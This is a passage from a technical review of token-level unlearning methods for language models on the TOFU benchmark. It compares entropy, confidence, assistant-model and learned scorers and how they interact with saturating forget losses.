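The score that takes the least compute is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The SimImp weight is based on this score. Using it assumes that grammar leaves little choice about the next word, while a fact such as a genre or a date could easily have been different. Like SeUL's low-probability rule, it misses facts that the model has memorised almost perfectly.

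Koh and colleagues argue that a single probability leaves out too much, because it doesn't show what the model considered instead. Their score, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), uses the entropy of the whole prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} q_v \log q_v,$$

where $q_v$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For a fixed confidence $p$, it is lowest when a single competitor has all the rest and highest when every other token in the vocabulary has an equal part. At a confidence of 0.60 and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it can be anywhere from 0.67 to 5.4.

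The weight is the token's entropy divided by the average entropy in the answer:

$$w_t^{\text{ETW}} = \frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}.$$

The weights of the $n$ answer tokens average 1, and the program treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. The gradient also has a factor of $1-p$, so a token's influence is proportional to $H(1-p)$, which counts uncertainty twice, through $H$ and through $1-p$.

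Koh and colleagues also divide the logits by a temperature, which they tuned between 0.7 and 1.5, before computing the entropy. A higher temperature favours grammatical tokens. For a token with a confidence of 0.995 and one competitor, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the entropy from 0.03 to 0.13, but the entropy of a very uncertain token hardly changes.

Entropy helps when the model assigns the same probability to a fact and a choice of phrasing. Suppose the model gives "Love" a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over 20 other genres. The entropy is 0.62. An adverb that also has a probability of 0.90, with two synonyms sharing the rest equally, has an entropy of 0.39. The score $1-p$ is 0.10 for both tokens, but entropy ranks the genre higher.

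It does not help when the phrasing is much less predictable than the fact. If "predominantly" has probability 0.60, "mainly" 0.25 and "mostly" 0.15, the entropy is 0.94, well above that of the genre. The entropy at "love" would reach 0.94 only if the remaining probability were split equally among about 460 other tokens.

The answer that begins "Carmen Montenegro's parents both had respectable professions" is a real example of this error. Yüce and colleagues found that entropy gave high weights to "respectable", "both" and "had", none of which states a profession. Many continuations were possible after "parents", and many adjectives would have fitted before "professions". Entropy measures how many continuations are plausible but not whether they would change the fact. ETW could in principle correct this by adding up the probabilities of synonyms before computing the entropy, but it does not.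 The entropy at "predominantly" would then fall from 0.94 to zero, because all three adverbs mean the same thing.

Koh and colleagues report a better result for ETW on the same "Love Inspired" answer, where it was the only one of the seven weightings they compared that picked out the genre alone. The model had evidently learned the phrasing of that answer more firmly than the invented value of 0.60 for "predominantly" implies. Their visualisation also shows ETW highlighting "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist".

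The highlighted pieces also show that entropy tends to give more weight to the first piece of a fact and little to the rest. Suppressing "Opt" may be enough to stop the model from naming the profession, but a test that supplies "Opt" could still recover the remaining pieces.

### Disagreement between assistant models

Facts can also be found by asking which tokens only the forget data makes predictable. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, do this with two assistant models, in a method they call Selective Unlearning. In its simplest version, one assistant trains on all the data and the other only on the retain set. The mask selects a token when their probabilities for it, $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$, differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

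$$\left|p^{(1)}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - p^{(2)}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right| > \gamma.$$

Both assistants should predict "of" after "in the genre", but only the first could have learned "Love Inspired". Unlike $1-p$ and entropy, this score works well on a memorised fact, because the first assistant's high confidence widens the gap between the two assistants' predictions.

Memorised phrasing also widens the gap between the models' probabilities. If the model trained on all the data gives "predominantly" a probability of 0.97 and the model trained only on the retain set gives it 0.40, the difference is 0.57. A high threshold excludes the adverb but may also exclude facts. Koh and colleagues measured an average difference of only 0.54 in fact-token probability between two such models. Wan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 for TOFU.

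They tried two kinds of assistant, a pair of fine-tuned language models based on Mistral 7B and a pair of n-gram models, which estimate each word's probability by counting short word sequences and take up about 20 megabytes. On TOFU they used 3-grams, which predict each word from the two before it, and this context is too short for many facts. The words "genre of" precede many different genres in TOFU, so a 3-gram model gives "Love" a low probability whether or not its training data included Aysha Al-Hashim. The pair "Al-Hashim predominantly" probably occurs only in her answers and is always followed by "wrote". The two 3-gram models' probabilities would then differ greatly for "wrote" and hardly at all for "Love".

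For the language-model assistants on TOFU, the best-performing version compared a model trained on all the data with one trained on the forget set. This version reverses the rule and selects tokens on which the two models differ by *less* than the threshold, again 0.9. But both assistants have trained on the forget text and should predict nearly every token in it, including the grammar. Their difference would then be below 0.9 on almost every token, so the mask may have selected nearly all of the text. In the examples Yüce and colleagues show, both versions of Selective Unlearning tend to mark large parts of the answer.

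Wan and colleagues also extend the selection to the five-gram around each selected token (two tokens before it and two after), because their preliminary experiments showed that this helps remove the whole phrase. If the mask selects "Love" and "Inspired", the extension adds "genre", "of" and the full stop. With the invented confidence of 0.995, these three tokens add 0.015 to the sum of $1-p$, compared with 0.20 from "Love" and "Inspired". In a run long enough for the probabilities of all five tokens to collapse, the three added tokens would provide about 60% of the update.

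The algorithm printed in the paper instead works through the text from left to right and drops each unselected token when it reaches it, including those it has just added, so only the two preceding neighbours remain. If the mask selected only "Opt", the loss would cover "was an Opt" and omit the rest of "Optometrist", which the extension was most needed to include.

### Masking the question

Wu and Zhou need only one model. Their method, TokenUnlearn, masks all the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes:

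$$\Delta_t = \left|\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p(x_t \mid \tilde x_{<t})\right|,$$

where $\tilde x_{<t}$ is the same text with the nouns masked. The assumption is that a fact depends on what the question is about, while grammar would be the same for any question. They rescale $\Delta_t$ and the entropy to run from 0 to 1 within each answer, add them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and select the top 20% of tokens. They include entropy to catch facts that the model has learned only weakly.

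The mask covers only the question, and TOFU answers often repeat the person's name. When the model predicts "Love", the answer has already repeated "Aysha Al-Hashim", so masking her name in the question may have little effect on that prediction. The mask affects the prediction of the repeated name much more, because the model can no longer copy it from the question.

In an invented example, the mask lowers the probability of "Aysha" in the answer from 0.995 to 0.01, lowers those of the two genre tokens from 0.90 to 0.85, and hardly affects the rest. The log-probability of "Aysha" changes by 4.6 and that of each genre token by 0.06. After rescaling, "Aysha" gets a combined score of about 0.70, "predominantly" gets 0.30 because of its entropy, and each genre token gets 0.21. The top 20% of a 15-token answer is three tokens, so the method would select "Aysha", "predominantly" and only one of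 the two genre tokens. This problem should be common in answers that restate the question. The score should work much better on a bare answer such as "Love Inspired", where the name appears only in the question.

The fixed percentage also causes errors, because it selects three tokens from a 15-token answer whether the fact takes up one token or eight. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that masking nouns is a heuristic and that the scores may be less precise when a text refers to its subject with pronouns. They did not compare their scores with labelled tokens. Their theoretical argument that $\Delta_t$ identifies the useful gradients assumes that the masked words mainly affect the predictions of fact tokens, but the repeated name is a counterexample.

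For models that also take images, the developer can replace the picture instead. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents ViKeR, a method that gives the model the same question and answer with photographs of unrelated people and averages its predictions. Tokens whose averaged prediction has high entropy count as key tokens. In an answer giving a birthplace as Copenhagen, the first two pieces of the city's name are key, while "hagen" and "was born in" are not. Because ViKeR measures entropy without the picture that identifies the person, a fact can score highly even if the model predicts it with near certainty from the original photograph.

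### Conflict with the retain set

Yüce and colleagues define the tokens to forget by the harm that forgetting them would do. For any set $A$ of forget-text tokens, the retain conflict is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\left[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i\in A}\left(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\right)\right].$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is the loss on the retain set, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest possible forget loss for any token. The first difference measures damage to the retain set, and the sum measures how far the tokens in $A$ are from being fully suppressed. The conflict is the lowest total over all parameter settings. If it is zero, a model can fully suppress every token in $A$ and still reach the lowest possible retain loss.

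Their theorem rests on a separation assumption. It states that the forget tokens divide into a forget-specific group $F$ and a structural group $S$, and that there are numbers $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta > 0$ for which

$$\kappa(F) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(\{i\}) \ge \varepsilon + \delta \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

In other words, suppressing all the forget-specific tokens together costs less than suppressing any one structural token.

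Computing the conflict separately for every token would take a full training run per token. The recovery theorem replaces this with a single problem: choose the parameters and a mask together to minimise the retain loss plus the masked forget loss, where the mask must select a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the tokens. If $\rho$ is no larger than the true share of forget-specific tokens, the mask at every global minimum selects only tokens from $F$. If $\rho$ equals that share, the mask selects exactly $F$.

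The proof compares masks of the same size. These share the same constant terms, so the best mask is the one with the lowest conflict. Adding a token to a set never lowers its conflict. A mask drawn entirely from $F$ therefore has conflict at most $\varepsilon$. A mask containing any structural token has at least the conflict of that token alone, which is $\varepsilon + \delta$ or more, so it can't be the best. $\rho$ matters because a mask larger than $F$ has to include structural tokens.

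The assumption may fail for several reasons. The most basic is that the retain loss is computed only on retain texts. Although "of" is a structural token, the context "Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre" never occurs in those texts. A flexible enough model could suppress "of" after those words and nowhere else, with almost no increase in the retain loss. Structural tokens have a high conflict only if the model shares its grammar so widely between contexts that it can't make such exceptions. Large models do share a lot between contexts, but they can also memorise one author's answers, which requires the same kind of exception.

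Wording tokens are also misclassified as forget-specific. A model trained without Aysha Al-Hashim's answers isn't especially likely to write "predominantly" instead of "mainly" about her, so unlearning the adverb conflicts with the retain data no more than unlearning the genre does. Yüce and colleagues describe structural tokens as ones the model would often generate without having trained on the forget data. By that test, memorised phrasing is forget-specific. Low retain conflict identifies what the model learned from the forget text, including the writer's choice of words.

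The assumption is also strict because it compares a whole group with a single token. The conflict of one token can't exceed the range of its forget loss, since the model can always leave that token unsuppressed. For the constant-weight form of the loss, $p^\beta/\beta$, with $\beta = 7$, this range is 0.14, ignoring the weights on the two loss terms. For the assumption to hold on the 10% split, suppressing every fact about 20 authors would have to raise the retain loss, summed over 3,600 answers, by less than 0.14.

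With the loss as printed, $p^\beta\log p$, a low conflict would not even mean that the model can forget the token with few side effects, because at $\beta = 7$ that loss reaches its minimum while greedy decoding still produces the token.

Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may divide into the two groups only approximately, and that the developer has to estimate $\rho$. The theorem covers only scores that multiply the loss, but their main method also puts the score in the exponent.

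### Training the scorer

ATWU, the practical method, does not search over masks. It computes each token's score from the model's hidden vector $h_t$ at that position:

$$g_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ is a single learned vector. The hidden vector encodes the token itself as well as the text before it, so the scorer can use the identity of the word, which entropy ignores. At the start $w$ is zero and every token has a score of one half. One penalty then pushes scores towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near $\rho$.

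Training alternates between the model and the scorer. While the scorer trains, the model's parameters are frozen, so the retain loss is constant and adds nothing to the gradient with respect to $w$. Retain conflict affects the scorer only indirectly, through the changes that earlier updates made to the model's confidences.

The direct influence on a score comes from the token's own forget loss, $g\,p^{\beta g}\log p$. Ignoring the penalties, gradient descent changes the score in proportion to

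$$-p^{\beta g}\log p\,(1+\beta g\log p).$$

For $\beta = 7$ and a score of one half, this is 0.005 for a structural token at a confidence of 0.995, 0.046 for a genre token at 0.90, and $-0.067$ for "predominantly" at 0.60. The first scorer update raises the genre token's score about nine times as strongly as the structural token's, and lowers the score of "predominantly". This could help ATWU avoid the mistakes of $1-p$ and entropy, but the sign of the update depends only on whether the confidence is above 0.75, so a fact token at 0.60 would lose score just as quickly as "predominantly". The update also changes a vector that all tokens share, so a token's score depends on other tokens with similar hidden vectors.

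The expression approaches zero as confidence approaches 1, which explains why Yüce and colleagues' scorer did not find the fact when they trained it on a frozen model that had memorised the forget set. When they used a model trained only on the retain set, the scorer picked out "Hsiao" and "Yun-Hwa" in one answer and "community" and part of "LGBTQ" in another. Selective Unlearning also trains a retain-only model, as an assistant. ATWU avoids that extra training because the model it is unlearning gradually becomes more like a retain-only model.

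The linear form does not seem to be the main limitation, because the same kind of scorer, given ground-truth labels, separated fact tokens well after about a fifth of one pass through the forget set. Without labels, it has to learn from few updates. In the ablation experiments, the scorer was updated once every five model steps, which allows about 26 updates in ten epochs on the 10% split but at most four on the 1% split. For this reason, Yüce and colleagues name small forget sets as a weakness of the method.

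They also applied a trained scorer to TOFU-style sentences about real people. It gave high scores to "Michael", "Phelps" and "swimming" in one example and to the names of the Obamas' dogs in another. They take this as evidence that the scorer has not merely memorised the training names. It also suggests that the scorer has learned to recognise words that answer a question, whoever the question is about. Recognising these words helps find facts in a forget text, but it does not show which facts the model can lose without harm.

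### Ranking labelled tokens

Researchers test these scores on labelled tokens, usually by computing the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen fact token scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fact token, with ties counting half. A random score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Two studies did this on TOFU's 10% split, using different labels. Koh and colleagues used key words that Puning Yang and colleagues had marked by hand, and drew one curve for each score over the whole split. Yüce and colleagues used labels that Zhou and colleagues had obtained from ChatGPT, and averaged the AUCs of the individual answers. Koh and colleagues also tried a third set of labels, made by asking a fine-tuned model to reduce each answer to a short phrase.

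| Score | Koh and colleagues, hand labels | Yüce and colleagues, ChatGPT labels | Koh and colleagues, short phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (WGA) | chance or below | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| $1-p$ | 0.66 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.54 |
| Entropy (ETW) | at least 0.72 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.58 |
| Noun mask | – | 0.67–0.68 | 0.62 |
| Low-probability mask | – | 0.54–0.63 | – |
| Assistant models | – | 0.54–0.63 | – |
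| ATWU | – | 0.75 | – |

The first two rows contain the same information. WGA's weight, $p^\beta$, ranks tokens in the opposite order to $1-p$, so their AUCs must add up to 1.

The figures for $1-p$ also apply to plain gradient ascent, because the L1 norm of the logit gradient ranks tokens in the same order. At the start of unlearning, a fact token has a larger logit gradient than another token from the same set about two-thirds of the time. Gradient ascent therefore weakly favours fact tokens even without a mask or weights.

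The running example is too optimistic, because the groups overlap much more in real answers. Its fact tokens rank above all twelve structural tokens and below only "predominantly", which would give an AUC of 0.92. Koh and colleagues found that the model predicts some fact tokens with high confidence, and many of these are probably later pieces of a name or profession. An AUC also ignores the size of the differences, so we can't tell from 0.66 what share of the first update comes from facts.

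The studies have different results on whether entropy is a better score than $1-p$. Entropy beat $1-p$ by at least 0.06 with the hand labels, but the two were about equal with the ChatGPT labels. The difference may come from the labels, the temperature, or the choice between one overall curve and an average over answers. Most of the evidence for preferring entropy therefore comes from one study.

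AUC also penalises masks. A mask has only two values, so many pairs of tokens tie, and its AUC is the average of the share of fact tokens it selects and the share of other tokens it leaves out. The low-probability mask uses the same ranking as $1-p$ but scores lower because of these ties, which may also explain some of the gap between the assistant models and the continuous scores. The noun mask still does well. With the short-phrase labels, it selected 58% of the fact tokens and 34% of the others, which gives the 0.62 in the table. Koh and colleagues describe ETW as the best method under these labels too, but by this calculation the noun mask has a higher AUC.

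All three sets of labels have problems with open-ended questions. One question asks how Hsiao Yun-Hwa would advise aspiring authors. The hand labels mark "draw lessons from", "own experiences", "acknowledge", "appreciate" and several other words, while the fine-tuned model's short phrase was "Acknowledge and appreciate individually". It is hard to separate the information from the phrasing in such an answer. If annotators mark freely chosen words as key, a score that responds to free wording gets credit for finding them. The hand labels were also stored without spaces, and the program that matched them to the text made errors, such as marking "ther" and "the" in one answer where the annotators had marked "father" and "mother".

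In the comparison by Yüce and colleagues, ATWU has the highest AUC, 0.75, and varies least from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The standard deviation is 0.17 for confidence and the same for $1-p$, which only reverses the ranking. One standard deviation below the mean, the AUC is 0.66 for ATWU but only 0.50 for $1-p$, so in some answers the size of the logit gradient locates the fact no better than chance.

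## Choosing the tokens versus changing the loss

A score with an AUC of 0.75 still misranks many tokens, but it isn't obvious how much a perfect score would improve unlearning. Yüce and colleagues tested this by using the ChatGPT labels of Zhou and colleagues as a mask, which applied the forget loss only to tokens labelled as facts. They tried the mask with both the plain log-probability that gradient ascent lowers and the saturated loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model assigns a token less probability.

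### Two changes and four runs

GradDiff and WGA use the same two losses as the masked runs but apply them to every answer token, so the four runs form a two-by-two comparison. All four use TOFU's 10% split and Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives UQ, the percentage drop in the worst-case paraphrase score on the forget set minus the percentage drop in the retain score.

| Tokens with a forget loss | Plain ascent | Saturated loss |
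|---|---|---|
| All answer tokens | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Labelled fact tokens | 39.5 | 86.2 |

The labels alone raise GradDiff's score by 14.7 points, and the saturated loss alone raises it by 16.7. The combination would score 56.2 if these gains added up, but it scored 30 points more.

The extra points come entirely from better forgetting. The worst-case score on the forget set dropped by 37.8% with GradDiff, 47.4% with labels, 50.0% with the saturated loss and 90.2% with both, whereas adding the two separate improvements would give a drop of 59.6%. The retain score dropped by 13.0%, 7.9%, 8.5% and 3.9%, in the same order, and the last figure is close to the 3.4% that adding the improvements would give. None of the four runs noticeably changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

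### Why the gains more than add up

A mask drops tokens that don't express the fact, while a saturated loss drops tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. If only one of them is used, the tokens that the other would have dropped can still account for most of the update.

This effect can be large. In the running example, suppose that partway through training the confidence $p$ is 0.95 for the twelve structural tokens, 0.01 for "predominantly" and one genre token, and 0.90 for the other genre token. Only that last token still needs unlearning. The next table shows its share of the total push, measured by the token weight times $1-p$, with a saturation exponent of 2.

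| Tokens with a forget loss | Plain ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All answer tokens | 4% | 13% |
| Fact tokens only | 9% | nearly 100% |

With labels and plain ascent, the collapsed genre token accounts for 91% of the push. With the saturated loss on all tokens, the structural tokens account for 87%. The confidences in this example are invented, but the measured scores show a similar pattern.

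The tuned settings point to the same explanation. Yüce and colleagues chose a forget weight of 0.12 for GradDiff and 1.16 for WGA, with almost the same retain weight (0.80 and 0.79). If the program treats the saturation factor as a constant, a token at confidence 0.90 gets a push of 0.012 under GradDiff and 0.093 under WGA, nearly eight times as much. At a confidence of 0.01, the push is 0.12 under GradDiff and less than 0.0001 under WGA. Plain ascent seems to need a small forget weight to keep collapsed tokens from doing too much damage, but a small weight also weakens the push on facts the model still knows. Perfect labels do not remove this problem, since fact tokens collapse too.

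### Whether the four runs had equal tuning

GradDiff and WGA each had 50 tuning trials on this model and split. The trials maximised the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets, not UQ, so either method might have reached a higher UQ with other settings. The paper's list of selected settings omits both runs with labels.

Borrowed settings could exaggerate the interaction. If the labelled run with plain ascent kept GradDiff's forget weight of 0.12, that weight was chosen for a loss over the whole answer and may be too weak for two or three tokens. If the labelled run with the saturated loss used the settings of ATWU, the team's own method, it had a forget weight of 3.00 and an exponent of 7, compared with 1.16 and 2.14 for WGA. The increase from 41.5 to 86.2 would then reflect the different settings as well as the labels.

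Each score also comes from a single run, and other results in the same paper suggest how much the scores can vary for other reasons. SatImp, as tuned there, has nearly the same weighting as WGA, yet it scored 60.7 and WGA scored 41.5. ATWU scored 78.1 in the final experiments but 66.6 with an earlier version of the code. WGA's two-point lead over plain ascent with perfect labels, which scored 39.5, therefore means very little, though Yüce and colleagues point it out. The combined method's lead is far larger than any of these differences.

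The labels also suit the test unusually well, because both focus on the direct answer to each question. A request to delete everything about a person would need broader labels, and the mask's advantage might then be smaller.

Replacing the labels with ATWU's learned scores shows how much the accuracy of the token scores matters under each loss. The learned scores gave a UQ of 27.2 with plain ascent, barely above GradDiff, and 58.5 with the saturated loss, which is 17 points above WGA but 28 below the result with the labels. Putting the score into the exponent as well raised UQ to 78.1, so changing the loss recovered most of the UQ lost by using less accurate scores.

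### Masks and entropy weights under TOFU's own test

Koh and colleagues kept the ascent loss and mainly varied the token weights, with NPO as a comparison. They trained for ten epochs on each TOFU split and measured forget quality, which is based on a test of whether the unlearned model's answers resemble those of a model retrained without the forget set. The table gives $-\log_{10}$ of that test's p-value on the 10% split. Lower is better, and a value below 1.3 passes the usual threshold.

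| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2.6 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Entity mask | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Noun mask | 2.8 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| WGA | 2.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| NPO | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| ETW (entropy) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

On the 1B model, both masks did worse than GradDiff, though the noun mask only slightly. The entity mask tends to select names from the question and miss professions, which is consistent with its poor result.

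The mask runs also used smaller forget weights: 0.04 for entities and 0.06 for nouns, compared with 0.10 for GradDiff. Koh and colleagues chose each weight by minimising the product of $-\log_{10} p$ and the percentage loss in model utility. This product can be small because the model forgot well or because it hardly changed. At 7B, the selected noun-mask run lost only 0.1% of its utility and was far from passing. On the 5% split at 7B, the selected entity-mask run had the same p-value as the model before unlearning. Some of these results therefore reflect the selection rule more than the masks. Koh and colleagues also tuned a temperature for ETW, while the exponents of WGA and SatImp mostly followed earlier papers.

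NPO passed the threshold in all nine combinations of model and split, and ETW passed in eight. At 7B, NPO, which doesn't choose tokens, had the best forget quality, but it lost 6.3% of model utility on the 10% split, compared with 1.8% for ETW.

NPO's settings show how a loss that pushes less as the whole answer becomes less probable can replace careful choice of the forget weight. On the 1B model and the 10% split, NPO had a forget weight of 200, 2,000 times GradDiff's, and a $\beta$ of 0.5. By the printed formulas, the two methods' forget terms push equally hard once an answer has become about 16 million times less probable than at the start. NPO therefore pushes very hard at first and nearly stops once the answer's probability has fallen far enough.

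WGA shrinks each token's update as that token's probability falls, but it failed on all three models. A saturating loss therefore doesn't guarantee a good result under this test, which also penalises excessive forgetting.

### What a model that never saw the fact still predicts

Koh and colleagues also compared unlearned models by the average probability they assigned to hand-labelled fact tokens. On the 10% split, this average was 0.957 for the original 1B model and 0.415 for the retrained one. GradDiff lowered it to 0.578, the noun mask to 0.539, the entity mask to 0.647, and ETW to 0.415, which matches the retrained model to three decimals.

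Teacher forcing can produce a value as high as 0.415 even in a model that never read about these authors. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Optometrist" into three pieces, and the retrained model gives the first a probability of 0.02 and the other two 0.95 each. The average is 0.64, although the model would almost never name the profession on its own.

The labels also include words that are easy to predict. In an answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, they cover most of the book title "The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership: A Blueprint", as well as "deep understanding" and "technical fields". A model that was never trained on text about the book can still predict "of" after "The Immutable Laws", and "understanding" is a likely word after "exhibiting a deep".

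A model can match the retrained model's average probability on fact tokens and still differ from it on individual tokens. For example, a model that gave two fifths of the fact tokens a probability near one and the rest a probability near zero would average about 0.4. WGA came close to the retrained average, at 0.422, but failed the forget-quality test, while NPO passed despite staying well above that average, at 0.568. On the 3B model, the retrained average was 0.422, and TNPO came closer to it, at 0.436, than ETW did, at 0.471.

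### Hand labels against saturation

Puning Yang and colleagues compared their hand-label weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with the saturation weight $p/(p+1)$. They write that saturation is better at retention and that labels give more complete forgetting. But their table of extraction strength (ES), which should be high on retain data and low on forget data, shows the opposite for both models on TOFU's 1% split.

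| Weighting | Phi-1.5, retain | Phi-1.5, forget | Llama 2 7B, retain | Llama 2 7B, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

In this setting, label weights led to more retention and saturation weights led to more forgetting. The written claim refers to a figure that covers several settings, so it may hold in some of the others. The table may also contain an error. Both Llama values for saturation also appear, to four decimals, in two different rows of the paper's results for label weights, though this could be a coincidence.

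Multiplying the weights gave the best retention on both models, but the amount of forgetting was between the amounts for the two methods used separately. This is weaker evidence for combining the methods than the result of Yüce and colleagues, and it comes from runs without a retain term, on only 40 questions.

In a more informative comparison in the appendix, Yang and colleagues varied the weight on key tokens from 0 to 1 and gave the remainder to all other tokens. They repeated this with NPO. The runs below include a retain term and use Llama 2 7B on the 10% split, where ES was about 0.85 on both sets before unlearning.

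| Loss and weights | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, equal weights | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff, key tokens only | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| NPO, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| NPO, key tokens only | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Changing the loss from ascent to NPO raised retention by 0.46, compared with 0.05 for restricting ascent to the key tokens. With NPO, the labels made almost no difference. NPO also forgot less, but in a separate experiment on the same model and split, WGA kept retention at 0.65 with an ES of only 0.003 on the forget set.

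Part of this advantage may come from the weight on the forget term. GradDiff weighted forgetting and retaining equally here, while Yüce and colleagues ended up with a forget weight about a seventh of the retain weight. A smaller forget weight might have prevented much of the retention loss in these ascent runs.

Extraction strength is also a poor way to judge labels, because it cannot distinguish a model that has lost the fact from one that has lost the phrasing. On the 1% split without a retain term, ascent on the key tokens alone lowered Llama 2's extraction strength from 0.855 to 0.110, while ascent on all the other tokens lowered it to 0.094.

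Selecting tokens by label or weighting them by saturation did not remove the need for a retain term on the larger splits. Without a retain term, ascent on the key tokens alone and WGA each reduced Llama 2's ES on the retain set to zero on the 5% and 10% splits.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou offer a theoretical reason to expect large gains from choosing tokens. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of one token's loss and $\omega_i$ its weight, so that the forget update follows $\hat g = \sum_i \omega_i g_i$. They assume that the directions which remove the targeted knowledge form a subspace $\mathcal U$ of the parameter space. The part of $\hat g$ inside $\mathcal U$ is signal, and the part at right angles to it is noise:

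$$\text{SNR}(\hat g) = \frac{\|P_{\mathcal U}\,\hat g\|^2}{\|P_{\mathcal U^\perp}\,\hat g\|^2}.$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the subspace in its subscript. They assume that the average gradient of each token in the set $\mathcal K$ of knowledge-critical tokens lies in $\mathcal U$, and that the average gradient of every other token lies in $\mathcal U^\perp$, the space of directions perpendicular to $\mathcal U$. The average gradient of a knowledge-critical token is therefore perpendicular to that of any token outside $\mathcal K$. Under this assumption, a mask that keeps all of $\mathcal K$ leaves the average signal unchanged.

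The argument then bounds the noise. If the noise parts of different tokens have a correlation of at most $\rho$, an answer of $T$ tokens satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|P_{\mathcal U^\perp}\hat g\|^2 \le \bigl(1+\rho(T-1)\bigr)\sum_i \omega_i^2\,\mathbb E\,\|P_{\mathcal U^\perp} g_i\|^2.$$

Setting a token's weight to zero removes its term from the sum. If all tokens are about equally noisy, keeping 20% of them lowers the bound by 80%. Wu and Zhou conclude that perfect selection improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of order $T/|\mathcal K|$, which is 7.5 for two fact tokens in a 15-token answer.

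The last step does not follow from the bound. The proof divides the upper bound for the whole answer by the upper bound for the selected tokens, but the actual noise of the whole answer could be far below its bound. If the gradients of the other tokens mostly cancelled one another, removing them would barely reduce the noise.

Experiments can test the assumption that the gradients are at right angles. A small step along $g_i$ changes the loss on token $j$ in proportion to $g_i \cdot g_j$. If the gradients of fact tokens were perpendicular to all others, training on fact tokens alone would, on average and to first order, leave the loss on the rest of the sentence unchanged. But Zhou and colleagues found that the loss on general words rose when they unlearned only the words that carried the fact.

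The theory also attributes harm to retained knowledge mainly to directions outside $\mathcal U$. But the retain set contains many facts of the same kind, such as other authors' genres and professions, and the model may well use the same parameters to recall them. With nearly ideal labels and plain ascent, Yüce and colleagues still measured a 7.9% drop in the retain score.

The theory's most important gap for choosing between selecting tokens and changing the loss is that it describes only a single update. It counts a fact token's gradient as signal however confident the model is in that token, so lowering the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 looks as useful as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5. The theory therefore cannot represent the problem that saturation addresses.

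### TokenUnlearn's results

Wu and Zhou tested their selection of the top 20% of tokens with four losses on TOFU's 10% split, adding a small penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data. The table gives ES on the retain set, then on the forget set.

| Loss and tokens | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, all tokens | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.17 |
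| Ascent, selected tokens | 0.28 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.12 |
| WGA, all tokens | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.11 |
| WGA, selected tokens | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.07 |

Selection improved both retention and forgetting for each loss on each model. A weaker forget term alone would not explain this, because it should make a model forget less. However, the experiment had no control run with a random 20% of tokens, so it does not show how much of the gain depends on which tokens are selected.

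These runs form another two-by-two comparison, and here the gains in retention overlap. On Llama 2, selection alone raised retention by 0.21 and WGA alone by 0.22, but together they raised it by only 0.26. The other two models show the same pattern. On Llama 2, adding WGA to the selected tokens also weakened forgetting slightly. The retention penalty had only a tenth of the forget term's weight, so excessive forgetting may have been the main problem, and either change could reduce it.

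The paper's figures for forget quality are hard to compare with those of other studies. In the paper, ascent on all tokens passed the test on Llama 2 and the 10% split, with a p-value of about 0.27. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on the same model and split, GradDiff failed it with a p-value below $10^{-6}$. Even the p-value before unlearning differs, from about $10^{-7}$ in one paper to $10^{-25}$ in the other, so the starting models must have been quite different.

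Wu and Zhou also used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Ascent on all tokens lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.1% to 42.2%. Selecting tokens changed this only to 42.1%, but switching from ascent to NPO lowered it to 34.7%. On Qwen 3, selection lowered biology accuracy by 2.1 points and NPO lowered it by 6.7. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, selection raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.4 points and NPO raised it by 0.9.

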